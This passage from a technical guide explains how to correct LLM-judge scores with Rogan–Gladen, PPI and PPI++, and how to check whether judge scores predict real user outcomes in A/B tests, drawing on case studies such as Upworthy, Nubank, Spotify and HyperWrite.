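The older correction comes from epidemiology. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. A pass/fail judge is an imperfect test for good replies, so Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the same formula to it. Rearranging the previous section's formula for the judge's pass rate, with J again standing for Se + Sp − 1, gives the true rate:

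p = (judge's pass rate + Sp − 1) / J

The corrected rate is (0.5855 + 0.95 − 1)/0.85, or 63%, for the control arm. For the treatment arm, where J is 0.82, it is 0.533/0.82, or 65%.

The company has to estimate Se and Sp from a calibration set, which is a set of conversations that both people and the judge have scored. Suppose the judge alone scores N conversations in an arm and passes a share q of them, and that the arm's calibration set contains m₁ solved and m₀ unsolved conversations. The variance of the corrected rate is then approximately

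[q(1 − q)/N + (1 − p)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + p² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / J²

Dividing the variance by J² makes the method fragile. With a J of 0.2, the standard error is five times what the noise in the pass rate and error rates alone would produce.

Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, using 1,000 judged replies and 200 labels. Their 95% intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time, whatever that accuracy was, while intervals around the raw pass rate almost never did. Lee and colleagues also shorten their intervals by choosing how many good and bad replies to label, after a pilot with about ten of each. They label more good replies when the judge passes most replies or often fails good ones. Choosing the mix this way suits a test set with known answers better than live conversations, because a company doesn't know which conversations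 were solved until people have labelled them.

### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method of the same name (PPI) for scientific data sets. PPI corrects judge scores without estimating the judge's error rates. The average human score equals the average judge score plus the average gap between them (human score minus judge score). The judge can score thousands of conversations, so the average judge score is precise, and people need to label only enough conversations to estimate the gap. PPI makes no assumption about how the judge errs, and it works for ratings as well as pass/fail verdicts.

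In the support trial, the company would do the following in each arm:

1. Have the judge score N conversations, here 10,000, and take the mean.
2. Draw n further conversations at random, here 1,000, and have both people and the judge score them.
3. Subtract the judge's score from the human score for each of these, and take the mean of the gaps.
4. Add the two means.

The variance of the result is

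V = s_f²/N + s_g²/n

where s_f² is the variance of the judge's scores and s_g² is the variance of the gaps. The corrected Welch test divides the difference between the two corrected means by √(V_C + V_T), with one V for control and one for treatment. The table gives the expected results in percentage points.

| | Control | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's pass rate | 58.55 | 58.30 |
| Solved, but the judge fails it | 6.30 | 8.45 |
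| Not solved, but the judge passes it | 1.85 | 1.75 |
| Average gap, human minus judge | +4.45 | +6.70 |
| Corrected rate | 63.00 | 65.00 |

The gap between human labels and judge scores is larger in the treatment arm because the judge marks more of that arm's correct replies as wrong. Adding each arm's own gap to its mean judge score restores the gain of 2.0 points. The variance of the gaps is 0.080 in control and 0.098 in treatment, so the standard error of the difference is 1.50 points and the expected t is 1.33. The 1,000 human labels per arm alone would give a standard error of 2.15 points and an expected t of 0.93.

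Neither result is significant. The company needs about 3,200 labels per arm with PPI, or about 4,400 without the judge, for the expected t to reach 1.96. Even then, the test would miss the gain half the time.

These figures are for labelled conversations that are additional to the 10,000 the company already has. If the company instead labels 1,000 of those 10,000 and still averages the judge's scores over all 10,000, the standard error is slightly smaller, at 1.43 points.

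### How much weight the judge gets

PPI can give a noisier estimate than the human labels alone. This happens with the weak judge from the previous section, which has a sensitivity of 0.75 and a specificity of 0.70. In the control arm, the differences between its verdicts and the human labels have a variance of 0.27, while the human labels have a variance of 0.23. The correction therefore adds more noise than the judge's 10,000 verdicts remove.

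Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solved this by giving the judge a weight λ:

corrected mean = human mean on the n labels + λ × (judge's mean on the N conversations − judge's mean on the n labelled ones)

With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it is the human average. The two judge means in the brackets have the same expected value, so the estimate is unbiased whatever fixed λ the company uses. The weight that minimizes the variance is

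λ = Cov(human, judge) / [(1 + n/N) × Var(judge)]

It is 0.74 for control and 0.70 for treatment in the support example, and 0.39 for the weak judge in the control arm. The table compares the methods with 1,000 labels per arm.

| Method | Estimated gain | Standard error | Expected t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge only, uncorrected | −0.25 | 0.70 | −0.36 |
| Human labels only | +2.0 | 2.15 | 0.93 |
| Rogan–Gladen, calibrated in each arm | +2.0 | 1.75 | 1.14 |
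| PPI | +2.0 | 1.50 | 1.33 |
| PPI++ | +2.0 | 1.35 | 1.48 |

With PPI++, the expected t reaches 1.96 at about 2,000 labels per arm instead of 3,200.

In practice the company must estimate λ from the labelled conversations. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe the tuned method as essentially never worse than using human labels alone, but their theory is for large samples. *No Free Lunch* examines that claim for small samples. Arawjo cites work by Eyre and Madras, who found that PPI sometimes does worse than ordinary statistics when there are very few labels. In response, evalstats pulls the estimated λ toward a more stable target and adds the uncertainty in λ to the standard error.

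A single weight is the best possible correction for pass/fail scores, but not always for ratings. Suppose the replies a judge rates 3 are far better than those it rates 2, which are barely better than those it rates 1. A straight line relating the judge's ratings to human scores then fits badly. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) simulated such a judge and replaced each rating with the average human score of the replies that received it. Both corrections gave valid intervals, but replacing the ratings gave narrower ones than using a single weight.

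### One calibration set for both arms

Labelling both versions doubles the work, but reusing the current version's error rates for a new version can give a wrong estimate of the effect. The Rogan–Gladen correction can be computed with the reused rates, because it needs only the judge's sensitivity and specificity. If the support company applies the control arm's error rates to both arms, the treatment's corrected rate is 0.533/0.85, or 62.7%. The estimated effect is −0.3 points, which still has the wrong sign.

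When the judge has the same error rates in both arms, the estimate is the difference in its pass rates divided by J. Because J is positive, the correction cannot turn a loss into a gain. It enlarges the standard error by almost the same factor as the estimate, so t stays at −0.36 with 10,000 users per arm and would be −3.6 with a million.

Fiedler showed that the resulting bias equals the bias in the raw verdicts divided by the control arm's J. Here that is −1.95/0.85, or −2.3 points, which is larger in magnitude than the true gain. PPI++ can't avoid the problem by using labels from another model either. It would need a weight of 1/J to be unbiased with those labels, and Fiedler proves that it then becomes the Rogan–Gladen estimator.

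In Fiedler's simulations, the second of two models was 5 points more accurate than the first, and the judge had a J of 0.3 for the first. Shared calibration worked when J was the same for both models. Its bias grew as J rose for the second model, and once that J reached 0.6, the shared correction was further from the truth than the raw verdicts. PPI++ with labels from both models kept coverage close to 95% throughout.

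The same thing happened with real models on MMLU-Pro, where two judges had already reversed the order of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology. Fiedler set aside a third of the questions for calibration. The shared version of Rogan–Gladen used the correct answers only for Qwen, as if Qwen were the current model and Gemma 3 a challenger with no labelling budget. PPI++ used the same number of labels, split between the two models. The table shows Gemma 3's lead in percentage points.

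| | Biology, Mistral Large | Biology, Gemma 4 31B | Maths, Mistral Large | Maths, Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +4.8 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 | −4.6 | −3.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared | −33.0 | −21.8 | −8.9 | −5.7 |
| Rogan–Gladen, per model, twice the labels | −0.2 | −6.6 | −3.7 | −0.8 |
| PPI++, per model | +14.9 | +13.7 | −0.9 | −0.8 |

The shared correction made every estimate worse than the raw verdicts, and all four of its 95% intervals lay entirely on the wrong side of zero. Calibrating Rogan–Gladen separately for each model removed this false confidence, but with Mistral Large's biology verdicts the interval ran from −64 to +53 points, too wide to be useful. PPI++ was close to the true value on maths. On biology it identified the right winner but overstated the lead, and its interval for Mistral Large, from 5.9 to 23.7, just missed the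 true value. When J is near zero, PPI++ relies almost entirely on the human labels, so both overestimates probably come from the calibration questions Fiedler happened to draw.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference in J between the models, with confidence intervals. These figures clearly showed the problem with sharing labels on biology but not on maths, where the shared correction found a significant lead for the wrong model. Passing this check is therefore not enough to justify sharing labels.

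Raw verdicts can also give the right difference between two systems by luck. On law questions, Mistral Large passed 72% of Gemma 3's answers and 70% of Qwen's, although only 33% and 31% were correct. Both pass rates were about 39 points too high, so the errors cancelled almost exactly in the difference.

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) reuses an old calibration only if a diagnostic check shows that it still fits the new data. This saves few labels in an A/B test, because checking whether the judge's errors have changed requires labels from the new arm, and detecting a drop like the support judge's takes about 2,800 per arm. A company with that many labels should use them directly in PPI++.

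### Which correction needs fewer labels

For pass/fail scores with randomly drawn labels, Chen and colleagues proved that PPI++ with the best weight has the smallest variance of any standard estimator in large samples. Ordinary PPI has the next smallest variance and Rogan–Gladen the largest, unless the judge is perfect. In their simulated data sets of 2,000 items, with human labels for 1%, 5% or 10% of them, the PPI++ intervals were typically 35–55% narrower than those of ordinary PPI. When the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++.

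Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen for a different reason. If the share of good replies differs between the labelled set and the data the company wants to measure, PPI is biased but Rogan–Gladen is not, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both sets. *Causal Judge Evaluation* confirmed this. Rogan–Gladen's bias averaged less than 0.7 points, while the bias of a calibration method that depends on the share of good replies reached 14 points when 30% or 70% of the labelled replies were good.

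This matters if a team collected its labelled set months ago, but not if it draws the set at random from each arm of the current test, because the shares can then differ only by chance. Rogan–Gladen also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same in the labelled set and the test, which is risky in an A/B test because the new version may change them. PPI++ with labels from each arm is therefore the better default.

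Using a judge may not reduce the number of human labels needed. Lee and colleagues compared Rogan–Gladen, with unlimited judged replies, to averaging the same number of human labels. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least about 85% for Rogan–Gladen to do better, and higher still when the true rate is far from 50%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two replies, met this condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, even GPT-4.1-mini met it.

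Chen and colleagues also used Chatbot Arena votes from three comparisons between Claude Opus 4 and another model. They treated a random tenth of the votes in each comparison, about 40 to 50, as the human labels. The 90% intervals for Claude's win rate were 27–30 points wide with PPI++, 35–44 with PPI and 76–96 with Rogan–Gladen. By the usual formula, the human votes alone would have given intervals about 23–26 points wide. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, had a J of only 0.14 to 0.46, too low to add much information.

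*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) cites a 2025 proof that bias correction can save at most half of the labels if the judge is no more accurate than the systems it grades. The support judge grades 91% of conversations correctly and the assistant solves about 64%, so bias correction could save more than half of the labels here.

### Planning the number of labels

The saving depends on ρ², the squared correlation between the human and judge scores. According to Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, when the judge scores far more replies than people do, PPI++ reduces the number of labels needed by a share of roughly ρ². A ρ² of 0.5 halves it. A formula that Arawjo uses also covers smaller judged sets:

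effective labels = n / [1 − ρ² × (1 − n/M)]

where M is the total number of scored replies in the arm, including the labelled ones. For the support judge, ρ² is 0.69 in control and 0.63 in treatment. With n = 1,000 and M = 11,000, the labels are worth about 2,700 human labels in control and 2,300 in treatment. For the weak judge in the control arm, ρ² is 0.19 and 1,000 labels are worth only about 1,200.

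More labels cannot make up for too few judged conversations. An 80% chance of detecting the 2-point gain requires a standard error of 0.71 points, and the judge's averages over 10,000 conversations per arm already have a standard error of 0.70 points, so unweighted PPI would need 74,000 labels per arm. If the judge scored 100,000 conversations per arm, PPI++ would need about 3,250 labels, compared with about 9,000 for human labels alone.

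When both versions answer the same prompts, people should label both replies to each sampled prompt, and the company can then apply PPI++ to the differences. The number of human labels this saves depends on the correlation between the human differences and the judge's differences. A judge may be good at recognizing hard prompts but poor at choosing between two answers to them. If its scores have a correlation of 0.8 with the human scores but its differences have a correlation of only 0.4 with the human differences, PPI++ reduces the number of human labels needed by 16% rather than 64%.

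### Corrected tests in evalstats

Arawjo built PPI++ into nine common tests: Student's, Welch's and the paired t-test, Mann–Whitney, Wilcoxon signed-rank, and four tests for three or more groups. The simulations used judges that were biased, noisy or both, and ran each test on 200 data sets in each of 2,046 situations with no true difference. The false positive rates stayed close to 5%, including in situations where the same tests on uncorrected scores had rates far from 5%. In a further check of the whole package with three groups, the corrected tests detected real differences about 9 percentage points more often on average than tests on the human labels alone.

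PPI corrects an average of separate values, so it doesn't apply directly to rank tests, where each user's rank depends on everyone else's score. For Mann–Whitney, Arawjo instead corrects θ, the chance that a random treatment user scores higher than a random control user. The method calculates θ from all the judge's scores, then adjusts it by the difference between the human and judge values of θ in the labelled sample. For rank tests, the relevant correlation is Spearman's, which compares ranks, and the saving shrinks as the true effect grows. For pass/fail scores, Arawjo validated only Welch's test and the paired t-test.

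Arawjo's simulations also support rules of thumb for deciding whether a judge is worth using:

- Label at least 30 items per arm. The evalstats minimum of 15 items applies to human labels too.
- Aim for a ρ² of at least 0.4, which made each label worth about 1.5 in the simulations. At 0.6, it was worth about 2.3.
- If ρ² is below 0.2, drop the judge and analyse the human labels alone.

A ρ² of 0.4 corresponds to a κ of about 0.6, so the usual threshold for "substantial agreement" is a reasonable guide to whether a judge will reduce the number of human labels needed. Meeting it does not make the judge's raw scores safe to use without correction. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) points out that even modest agreement reduces the number of human reviews a team needs. That is true in principle, but near 0.2 the saving may not cover the cost of building and running the judge.

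The minimum of 30 labels keeps the test valid but does not make it sensitive. In the support trial, 30 labels per arm would leave a standard error of about 7 points, far too large to detect a 2-point gain. Small samples can work when the effect is large and the versions answer the same items. In Arawjo's simulated interview assistant, the judge's bias toward long feedback hid a real gain of 1.5 points out of 25. A correction based on 15 labelled sessions per version estimated the gain at 1.43, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

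### Random labels, a separately tuned judge and reliable raters

The correction requires human labels on a random sample from each arm. Teams often review only the conversations that the judge failed, because they expect to find problems there. In the support trial, labeling only those conversations would give an average gap of 15.2 points in control and 20.3 in treatment. Adding these gaps to the pass rates would give a gain of 4.8 points instead of 2.0. A team that wants to see more failures can label them at a higher rate, as long as it records each conversation's chance of selection and weights each label by the inverse of that chance.

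The labels should also match the unit of analysis. If the metric is each user's average, the company should sample users and label all their replies, so that each user contributes one difference between human and judge scores. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) handles a harder case in search, where people label single documents but the metric is the share of relevant documents among a query's top results. It rewrites the metric so that PPI can use the document labels, and its validation includes a production A/B test.

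The team must tune the judge on data other than the labelled conversations used for the correction. If it rewrites the judge's prompt after reading those conversations, the judge will agree with their labels better than with new ones, so the measured gap and the correction will both be too small. Arawjo recommends setting aside a separate tuning set before anyone looks at the data. The team can replace the judge without collecting new human labels, since the new judge can score the same conversations. But choosing among several judges by their results on those conversations is also tuning.

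A judge that agrees perfectly with people on a small sample may still make errors. If it matches all 30 human labels, every gap between judge and human scores is zero, so the corrected test becomes the uncorrected one. Yet a judge that is wrong about 9% of conversations would match all 30 labels about 6% of the time. To keep the standard error from being too small, Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary labels per arm, one where the judge scores slightly too high and one where it scores slightly too low.

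PPI corrects the judge toward the raters, so any bias the raters have remains in the corrected estimate. Suppose the raters also fail 3% of the treatment's correct replies because they look too short. The corrected treatment rate would be 63.05% instead of 65%, and the gain would almost vanish, however many labels the company bought. Raters should therefore not know which version wrote a reply, and at least two should score some of the same replies to check whether they agree. If they often disagree, the company needs to give them clearer instructions before it corrects the judge.

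## Whether a better score predicts better outcomes for users

With enough human labels, the support company can estimate how experts would have graded each version's replies, but it still doesn't know whether customers are better off. Experts may pass a reply that the customer finds too long to read, or one that fixes the problem but annoys the customer enough to cancel. A judge's score is a surrogate, a measure used in place of the outcome the company cares about, and correcting the judge's errors does not ensure that the score predicts that outcome.

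### Slow outcomes and faster substitutes

Companies use surrogates because the outcomes that matter most to them change slowly and by small amounts. Suppose 90% of the support company's customers renew each year and a better prompt would raise this to 90.2%. To detect this increase with 80% power, the company would need about 360,000 users per arm and would have to wait a year. A judge can grade the replies on the same day, and a new prompt usually changes the replies far more than it changes renewals.

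Many companies call their most important long-term outcome the North Star metric. *Powerful A/B-Testing Metrics and Where to Find Them* (2024) notes that many experiments fail to move it significantly. Jeunen and Ustimenko (2024), in *Learning Metrics that Maximise Power for Accelerated A/B-Tests*, built a faster substitute at ShareChat and the short-video app Moj. Their learned metric is a weighted sum of ten quick behavioural signals, such as sessions, active days and likes, with weights fitted to past experiments:

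1. Collect past experiments. The two apps supplied 153, of which 58 had a clear winner.
2. For a given set of weights, calculate the t statistic that the weighted sum would have produced in each experiment.
3. Adjust the weights to make the p-values small, with a heavy penalty for a significant result in favour of the version that really lost.
4. Check the metric on experiments left out of the fitting.

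Tests that combined the learned metric with the North Star metric and the best existing quick signal needed as little as an eighth of the users to reach the same level of significance as tests using the North Star alone. On its own, the learned metric raised statistical power by up to 78% over the North Star, but it did not significantly beat the best existing quick signal.

The penalty in step 3 is essential. Suppose the treatment was truly better in two past experiments. One metric gives t statistics of 1.90 and 3.50, and another gives −2.58 and 8.00. The second has the higher average, 2.71 against 2.70, but its −2.58 is a statistically significant result in favor of the wrong version. On the real data, metrics that Jeunen and Ustimenko tuned for the highest average t made errors of this kind, and those tuned on p-values did not. A judge's score carries the same risk.

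Some behavioural metrics are also quick to collect. Microsoft measures how much users edit a prompt before resending it, because rewording the same request suggests that the first answer failed.

### Four validity claims

People who call a score valid may mean any of four things, which Schultzberg separates by what the evidence compares.

| Claim | Unit of comparison | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
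| Output-level | Single replies | The judge agrees with human graders |
| Cross-system | Whole models | A benchmark ranks models as people do |
| Unit-level | Users within one experiment | Score and outcome for the same users |
| Trial-level | Changes to the product | Effects on the score and on users in many past experiments |

Teams usually check whether the score predicts user outcomes across individual outputs or across systems. But a launch decision depends on the trial-level claim that changes which raise the score also tend to improve outcomes for users.

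A 2-point gain in the judge's score does not show whether a change helped customers, even if the judge agrees with experts on every reply. Suppose the support company improves the assistant's search through help articles, and the share of correct replies rises by 2 points and the resolution rate by 1 point. Another change makes the assistant list every possible fix. The share of correct replies again rises by 2 points, because the right fix is always somewhere in the list, but the resolution rate falls by 1 point because many customers stop reading.

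The unit-level claim comes from clinical trials, where Ross Prentice proposed in 1989 that a good surrogate should carry the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. Schultzberg proves that this is not enough for a launch decision. The proof's example has four equally common kinds of change:

| Effect on score | Outcome gained per point of score | Effect on outcome |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 |
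| +1 | −1 | −1 |
| +2 | +0.5 | +1 |
| +2 | −0.5 | −1 |

Each change affects the outcome only through the score, so the score meets Prentice's condition in every experiment. But half of the changes that raise the score by 1 point harm users, and so do half of those that raise it by 2. A score can also fail Prentice's condition in every experiment even though the effect on the score matches the effect on the outcome each time. In ordinary offline evaluation, a team can't check Prentice's condition, because the judge grades test replies and the outcomes come from users who never saw those replies.

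### Noise in the record of past launches

To test the trial-level claim, a team needs a list of past changes, each with its estimated effects on the score and on users. R², the squared correlation between the true effects, measures the strength of the relationship. The team has only estimates of these effects, and the noise in them makes the relationship look weaker than it is.

In Schultzberg's running example, the outcome is the resolution rate of a support assistant. The true effects of past changes on the judge's score have a variance of 4 (in squared percentage points), and the evaluation estimates each effect with a standard error of 1 point, which adds a variance of 1. The real effects are therefore 4/5, or 0.8, of the variance the team sees. The true effects on resolution have a variance of 0.09, and each A/B test has a standard error of 0.3 points, which adds another 0.09. Here the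 real share is only 0.5. If the true R² is 0.6, the team will on average observe

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

The shares multiply because R² is the squared covariance divided by the product of the two variances. Independent errors increase both variances but don't change the covariance. The squared covariance is 0.216, so the true R² is 0.216/(4 × 0.09) = 0.6 and the observed R² is 0.216/(5 × 0.18) = 0.24.

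A team that relied on the uncorrected R² of 0.24 might discard a useful score. Subtracting the average squared standard errors from the observed variances gives 5 − 1 = 4 and 0.18 − 0.09 = 0.09, and recalculating R² with these variances gives 0.6. The corrected figure is still rough: in simulations with 200 past changes, a true R² of 0.5 and as much noise as signal, it was typically off by 0.17.

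The correction can also greatly overstate how well a score predicts outcomes. It assumes that the errors in the two estimates are independent. That assumption fails if the judge grades the same conversations that the A/B test measures, because a sample that happens to include many easy customers raises both results. When Schultzberg gave the errors a correlation of 0.5, the estimated R² was 0.98, although the true value was 0.6. A similar problem arises if the company ran A/B tests only on changes that had already done well offline. In one example with the same true value, the corrected estimate was 1.

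### Ship, test or drop

If the relationship is strong enough, a company can skip the A/B test for some changes. Schultzberg's rule assumes that true effects follow a normal distribution and that the new change comes from the same population as the past ones. In the running example, past changes raised the score by 0.5 points and resolution by 0.05 points on average. For a new change with an observed score gain of x points, the predicted effect on resolution is

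0.05 + 0.093 × (x − 0.5)

where 0.093 is the covariance (0.465) divided by the variance of the observed score effects (5). The true effect varies around this prediction with a standard deviation of 0.22 points.

The company then chooses a tolerable risk, here 10%. It ships the change if the chance that the change fails to help is at most 10%, drops it if the chance that the change helps is at most 10%, and otherwise runs an A/B test. The thresholds for shipping and dropping are +2.94 and −3.02 points.

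| Observed change in score | Predicted effect on resolution | Chance that it fails to help | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4.00 | −0.37 | 96% | Drop |
| −3.02 | −0.28 | 90% | Drop |
| 0 | 0.00 | 49% | A/B test |
| +2.00 | +0.19 | 19% | A/B test |
| +2.94 | +0.28 | 10% | Ship |
| +4.00 | +0.38 | 4% | Ship |

The 10% is the probability that this particular change fails to help, not the t-test's false positive rate. The company can calculate this probability only because it has a record of how earlier changes turned out.

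With these numbers, the company would ship 14% of its changes without an experiment, drop 6% and still test 80%. About 5% of the changes shipped without an experiment would fail to help, because most of them score well above the threshold of 2.94 points. They would exceed it by less if a team kept editing a prompt until its gain just passed 2.94. If the evaluation's standard error were 2 points instead of 1, the threshold would rise to 5.18 points. With an R² of 0.3, it would be 4.84 points, and the company would ship under 3% of its changes without an experiment.

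The rule is reliable only if the new change resembles the old ones. Schultzberg simulated a log that mixed two kinds of change, one with an R² of 0.72 and the other with 0.02. The pooled R² was 0.27. A rule fitted to the pooled log with a 5% risk target shipped about a tenth of the second kind, and 10.6% of those shipped changes failed to help. Prompt edits and model swaps should therefore have separate logs, although this makes each log shorter. Unrecognized mixtures are worse. When one change in five came from a hidden group with a weak link between score and outcome, 26% of shipped changes failed to help, although the company had set its limit at 10%.

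### Why the rule needs random audits

Once a company starts using the rule, it stops measuring outcomes for the changes it ships without a test. In the example, it gets new A/B results only for changes that moved the score by between −3.02 and +2.94 points. If large score gains stop helping users, perhaps because the team has learned to write prompts that score well with the judge, the remaining A/B tests may not show it.

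Schultzberg ran a simulation in which true score gains above 2 points became progressively worse for users from a certain date. Without audits, 31% of the shipped changes then failed to help, about six per period. A statistical monitor on the remaining A/B tests detected the problem in only 1.7% of runs.

The remedy is to run an A/B test on a random share of the changes that the company would otherwise ship directly. The company can launch each change immediately and keep a small group of users on the old version, so the audit causes little delay. In the running example, audited changes should raise resolution by 0.38 points on average, and a smaller average gain is a warning. When the simulated company audited 40% of these changes, it detected the problem in 96% of runs, typically after three or four periods. The choice has to be random because, if the company audited only the launches it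 had doubts about, the results would not represent the others.

### Two analyses of Upworthy headlines

Schultzberg also tried the method on real data. Upworthy, a news and entertainment website, ran 32,487 headline experiments between 2013 and 2015, and researchers later published them as an open archive. In each test, Upworthy randomly showed visitors different headlines for the same article. Schultzberg took one pair of headlines from each of 183 tests and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, rate each headline from 0 to 100 five times. The outcome was the click-through rate, the share of visitors who clicked.

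The corrected R² was 0.023, so the ratings explained almost none of the variation in the effects on clicks. Most of the variance was real (93% for the ratings and 74% for clicks), so noise does not explain the weak relationship. The fitted rule required a gain of 134 points on a 100-point scale to ship a change without an A/B test, so every change went to a test.

But the judge had rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, without holding back the point to make them click. Holding back the point may well get more clicks, so informativeness was unlikely to predict them. The result shows that the rule works as a safeguard when a company picks the wrong score, but it isn't evidence that no judge could predict clicks.

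Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, had the same model, GPT-4o-mini, predict something closer to the outcome, the click-through rate of a typical reader. They used 417 Upworthy tests in which only one of the two headlines was a question. They averaged ten predictions per headline and calibrated them, using people's clicks in other tests to learn how the model's predictions relate to real click-through rates.

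| Source of the estimate | Effect of a question headline on click-through rate | Share of the human effect |
|---|---|---|
| Real visitors | −0.116 points | 100% |
| Raw model predictions | −0.045 | 39% |
| Calibrated, linear regression | −0.056 | 48% |
| Calibrated, gradient-boosted trees | −0.072 | 62% |
| Calibrated, random forest | −0.079 | 68% |

The raw predictions had the right sign but recovered only 39% of the effect. The estimates from the two tree-based calibrations no longer differ significantly from the human one, but both are still about a third too small, and 417 tests are too few to tell whether this shortfall is real. Persson and colleagues' conclusion that these calibrations close the gap is therefore too strong. The comparison also concerns one average effect over hundreds of tests, whereas a company usually has to decide about one change at a time.

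The calibration needs human experiments to learn from, and it works for a new change only if two assumptions hold. The model's prediction must capture every way the change affects people, and the link between predictions and behaviour must be the same as before. A team can check the first assumption on old changes, but it may still fail for a new one. Persson and colleagues therefore call tests on simulated users "correct only by assumption", while a randomized test on people is correct by design. Long-term outcomes require more assumptions, because the model's clicks must stand in for human clicks, which must in turn stand in for something like retention.

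### How well scores have predicted live results

The most encouraging evidence comes from Nubank, a digital bank. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco et al., 2026) compares ten versions of an assistant for card-delivery questions with an older system. Judges checked the assistant for failures, such as not looking up the delivery data. The versions whose failure rate fell most, by about 20 to 25 points, also had the largest gains in customer satisfaction. The best gained 37 points on a score based on whether customers would recommend the company. One version whose failure rate barely changed had almost no gain in satisfaction.

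Ten versions are a small sample, and the older system was weak. It could only search help articles and pass customers to human staff, while later versions could track a card and order a new one. Judges and customers are both likely to notice improvements that large, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether a judge can predict the effect of rewording a prompt.

The results from the bank's other assistants are another reason to keep a separate record for each type of change. In the debt-management assistant, the failure rate fell by only 3.5 points but satisfaction rose by 40. In the credit-limit assistant, two of the failure rates fell by 15 and 11 points, and satisfaction rose by 4.5. A rule fitted to one assistant would have predicted satisfaction badly for the other.

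A less encouraging test comes from Squoosh, a company that sells AI reviews of web pages. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, Dooskin (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash predict the winners of 330 real A/B tests from screenshots of both versions. Its agreement with the actual results was only slightly better than chance (κ = 0.14). For the tests with a statistically significant winner, κ was 0.11 and the interval included zero. Raw accuracy would have hidden this weak agreement, because the new page usually wins in such collections and always choosing it would have been right about three times in four.

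Judges that used different models or prompts agreed with each other (κ of 0.74 to 0.88) far more than any of them agreed with the results (κ of about 0.2). Fifteen human experts agreed with each other at a κ of 0.53, but with the results no more than chance would produce. The judges and experts probably share beliefs about good design that don't always match how users behave. This evidence comes from web pages rather than chatbot replies, but high agreement between judges is just as weak a reason to expect a chatbot's users to agree with them.

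### Evaluations before experiments at Spotify

Spotify uses evaluations before experiments but does not replace experiments with them. This follows *Navigating the Evaluation Funnel to Optimize Iteration Speed for Recommender Systems* (Schultzberg and Ottens, 2024), which distinguishes verification from validation. The team uses a judge to verify that a change does what they intended, such as making recommendations more relevant, and then an A/B test to validate that users benefit.

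Spotify's *Beyond Winning* counts an A/B test as successful if it yields enough valid information for a product decision, for example by catching a regression or ruling out an idea, even if the new version doesn't win. About 64% of Spotify's tests meet this standard, though only the 12% mentioned earlier ship a positive result. Teams also roll back about 42% of launched experiments to prevent damage to secondary metrics such as session length, crash rates and retention, and no offline evaluation had flagged these problems. Spotify warns that the damage from one change may be tiny, such as a 0.2% fall in a metric nobody was watching, but that such losses add up. It therefore requires guardrail metrics, which track harm outside the change's main goal.

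In the first section's example, 100 of 1,000 new versions were real improvements, and about 22% of the declared winners were false. Suppose a judge first removes half of the 900 useless versions and 10 of the 100 good ones. The company then runs 540 tests instead of 1,000 and finds 72 real winners and about 11 false ones, so the false share falls to 14%. The share falls only if the judge's scores are related to the outcome. If the judge instead removes half of each group, the false share stays at 22% and the company loses half of its real improvements without finding out.

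A judge can also wrongly find no difference. Spotify mentions that the coding company Qodo found no improvement in its evaluations of Anthropic's Opus 4.5, although the model was much better at longer tasks.

After an experiment, Spotify runs its judges on the test data to see whether the version the judges preferred also did better with users. This is a good way to find where a judge goes wrong. A company that also wants to estimate R² should have the judge score a separate set of replies, to keep the errors independent.

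### Choosing a model by payments

HyperWrite, which makes an AI writing assistant, chooses models by whether users pay rather than by a surrogate metric. OpenAI's *Selecting a Model Based on Stripe Conversion* (2025) describes how HyperWrite looked for a cheaper replacement for Claude 3.5 Sonnet after finding that offline benchmarks did not predict subscriptions. HyperWrite randomly assigned new users to a model, showed everyone an upgrade offer after the same number of messages, and counted payments made through Stripe.

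| Model | Users | Paid | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (control) | 4,550 | 42 | 0.92% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4,513 | 58 | 1.29% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4,557 | 45 | 0.99% |

Payments are rare, so HyperWrite accepted weaker evidence than usual to finish the test sooner. It used a one-sided cutoff of 0.15 and planned for 60% power to detect a 30% drop in payments, which required 3,378 users per arm. Neither new model was significantly worse, and HyperWrite concluded that GPT-4.1 matched the old model at a lower price.

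The guide calls this a non-inferiority test, which should require evidence that the new model is not much worse. HyperWrite's rule required only that it not be significantly worse. Under that rule, GPT-4.1 would have passed with 33 payments, a rate 21% below the control's. That result would have failed a real non-inferiority test of whether the rate is at least 70% of the control's, with a p-value of 0.30. The actual results pass this test, with p-values of about 0.0005 for GPT-4.1 and 0.03 for GPT-4.1 mini. But they do not show that GPT-4.1 brings in more payments, since the two-sided p-value for its higher rate is 0.10.

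A first payment is a surrogate too, because it doesn't show whether the customer will still be subscribed next year. The guide recommends also tracking cancellations and the total value of each subscriber.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

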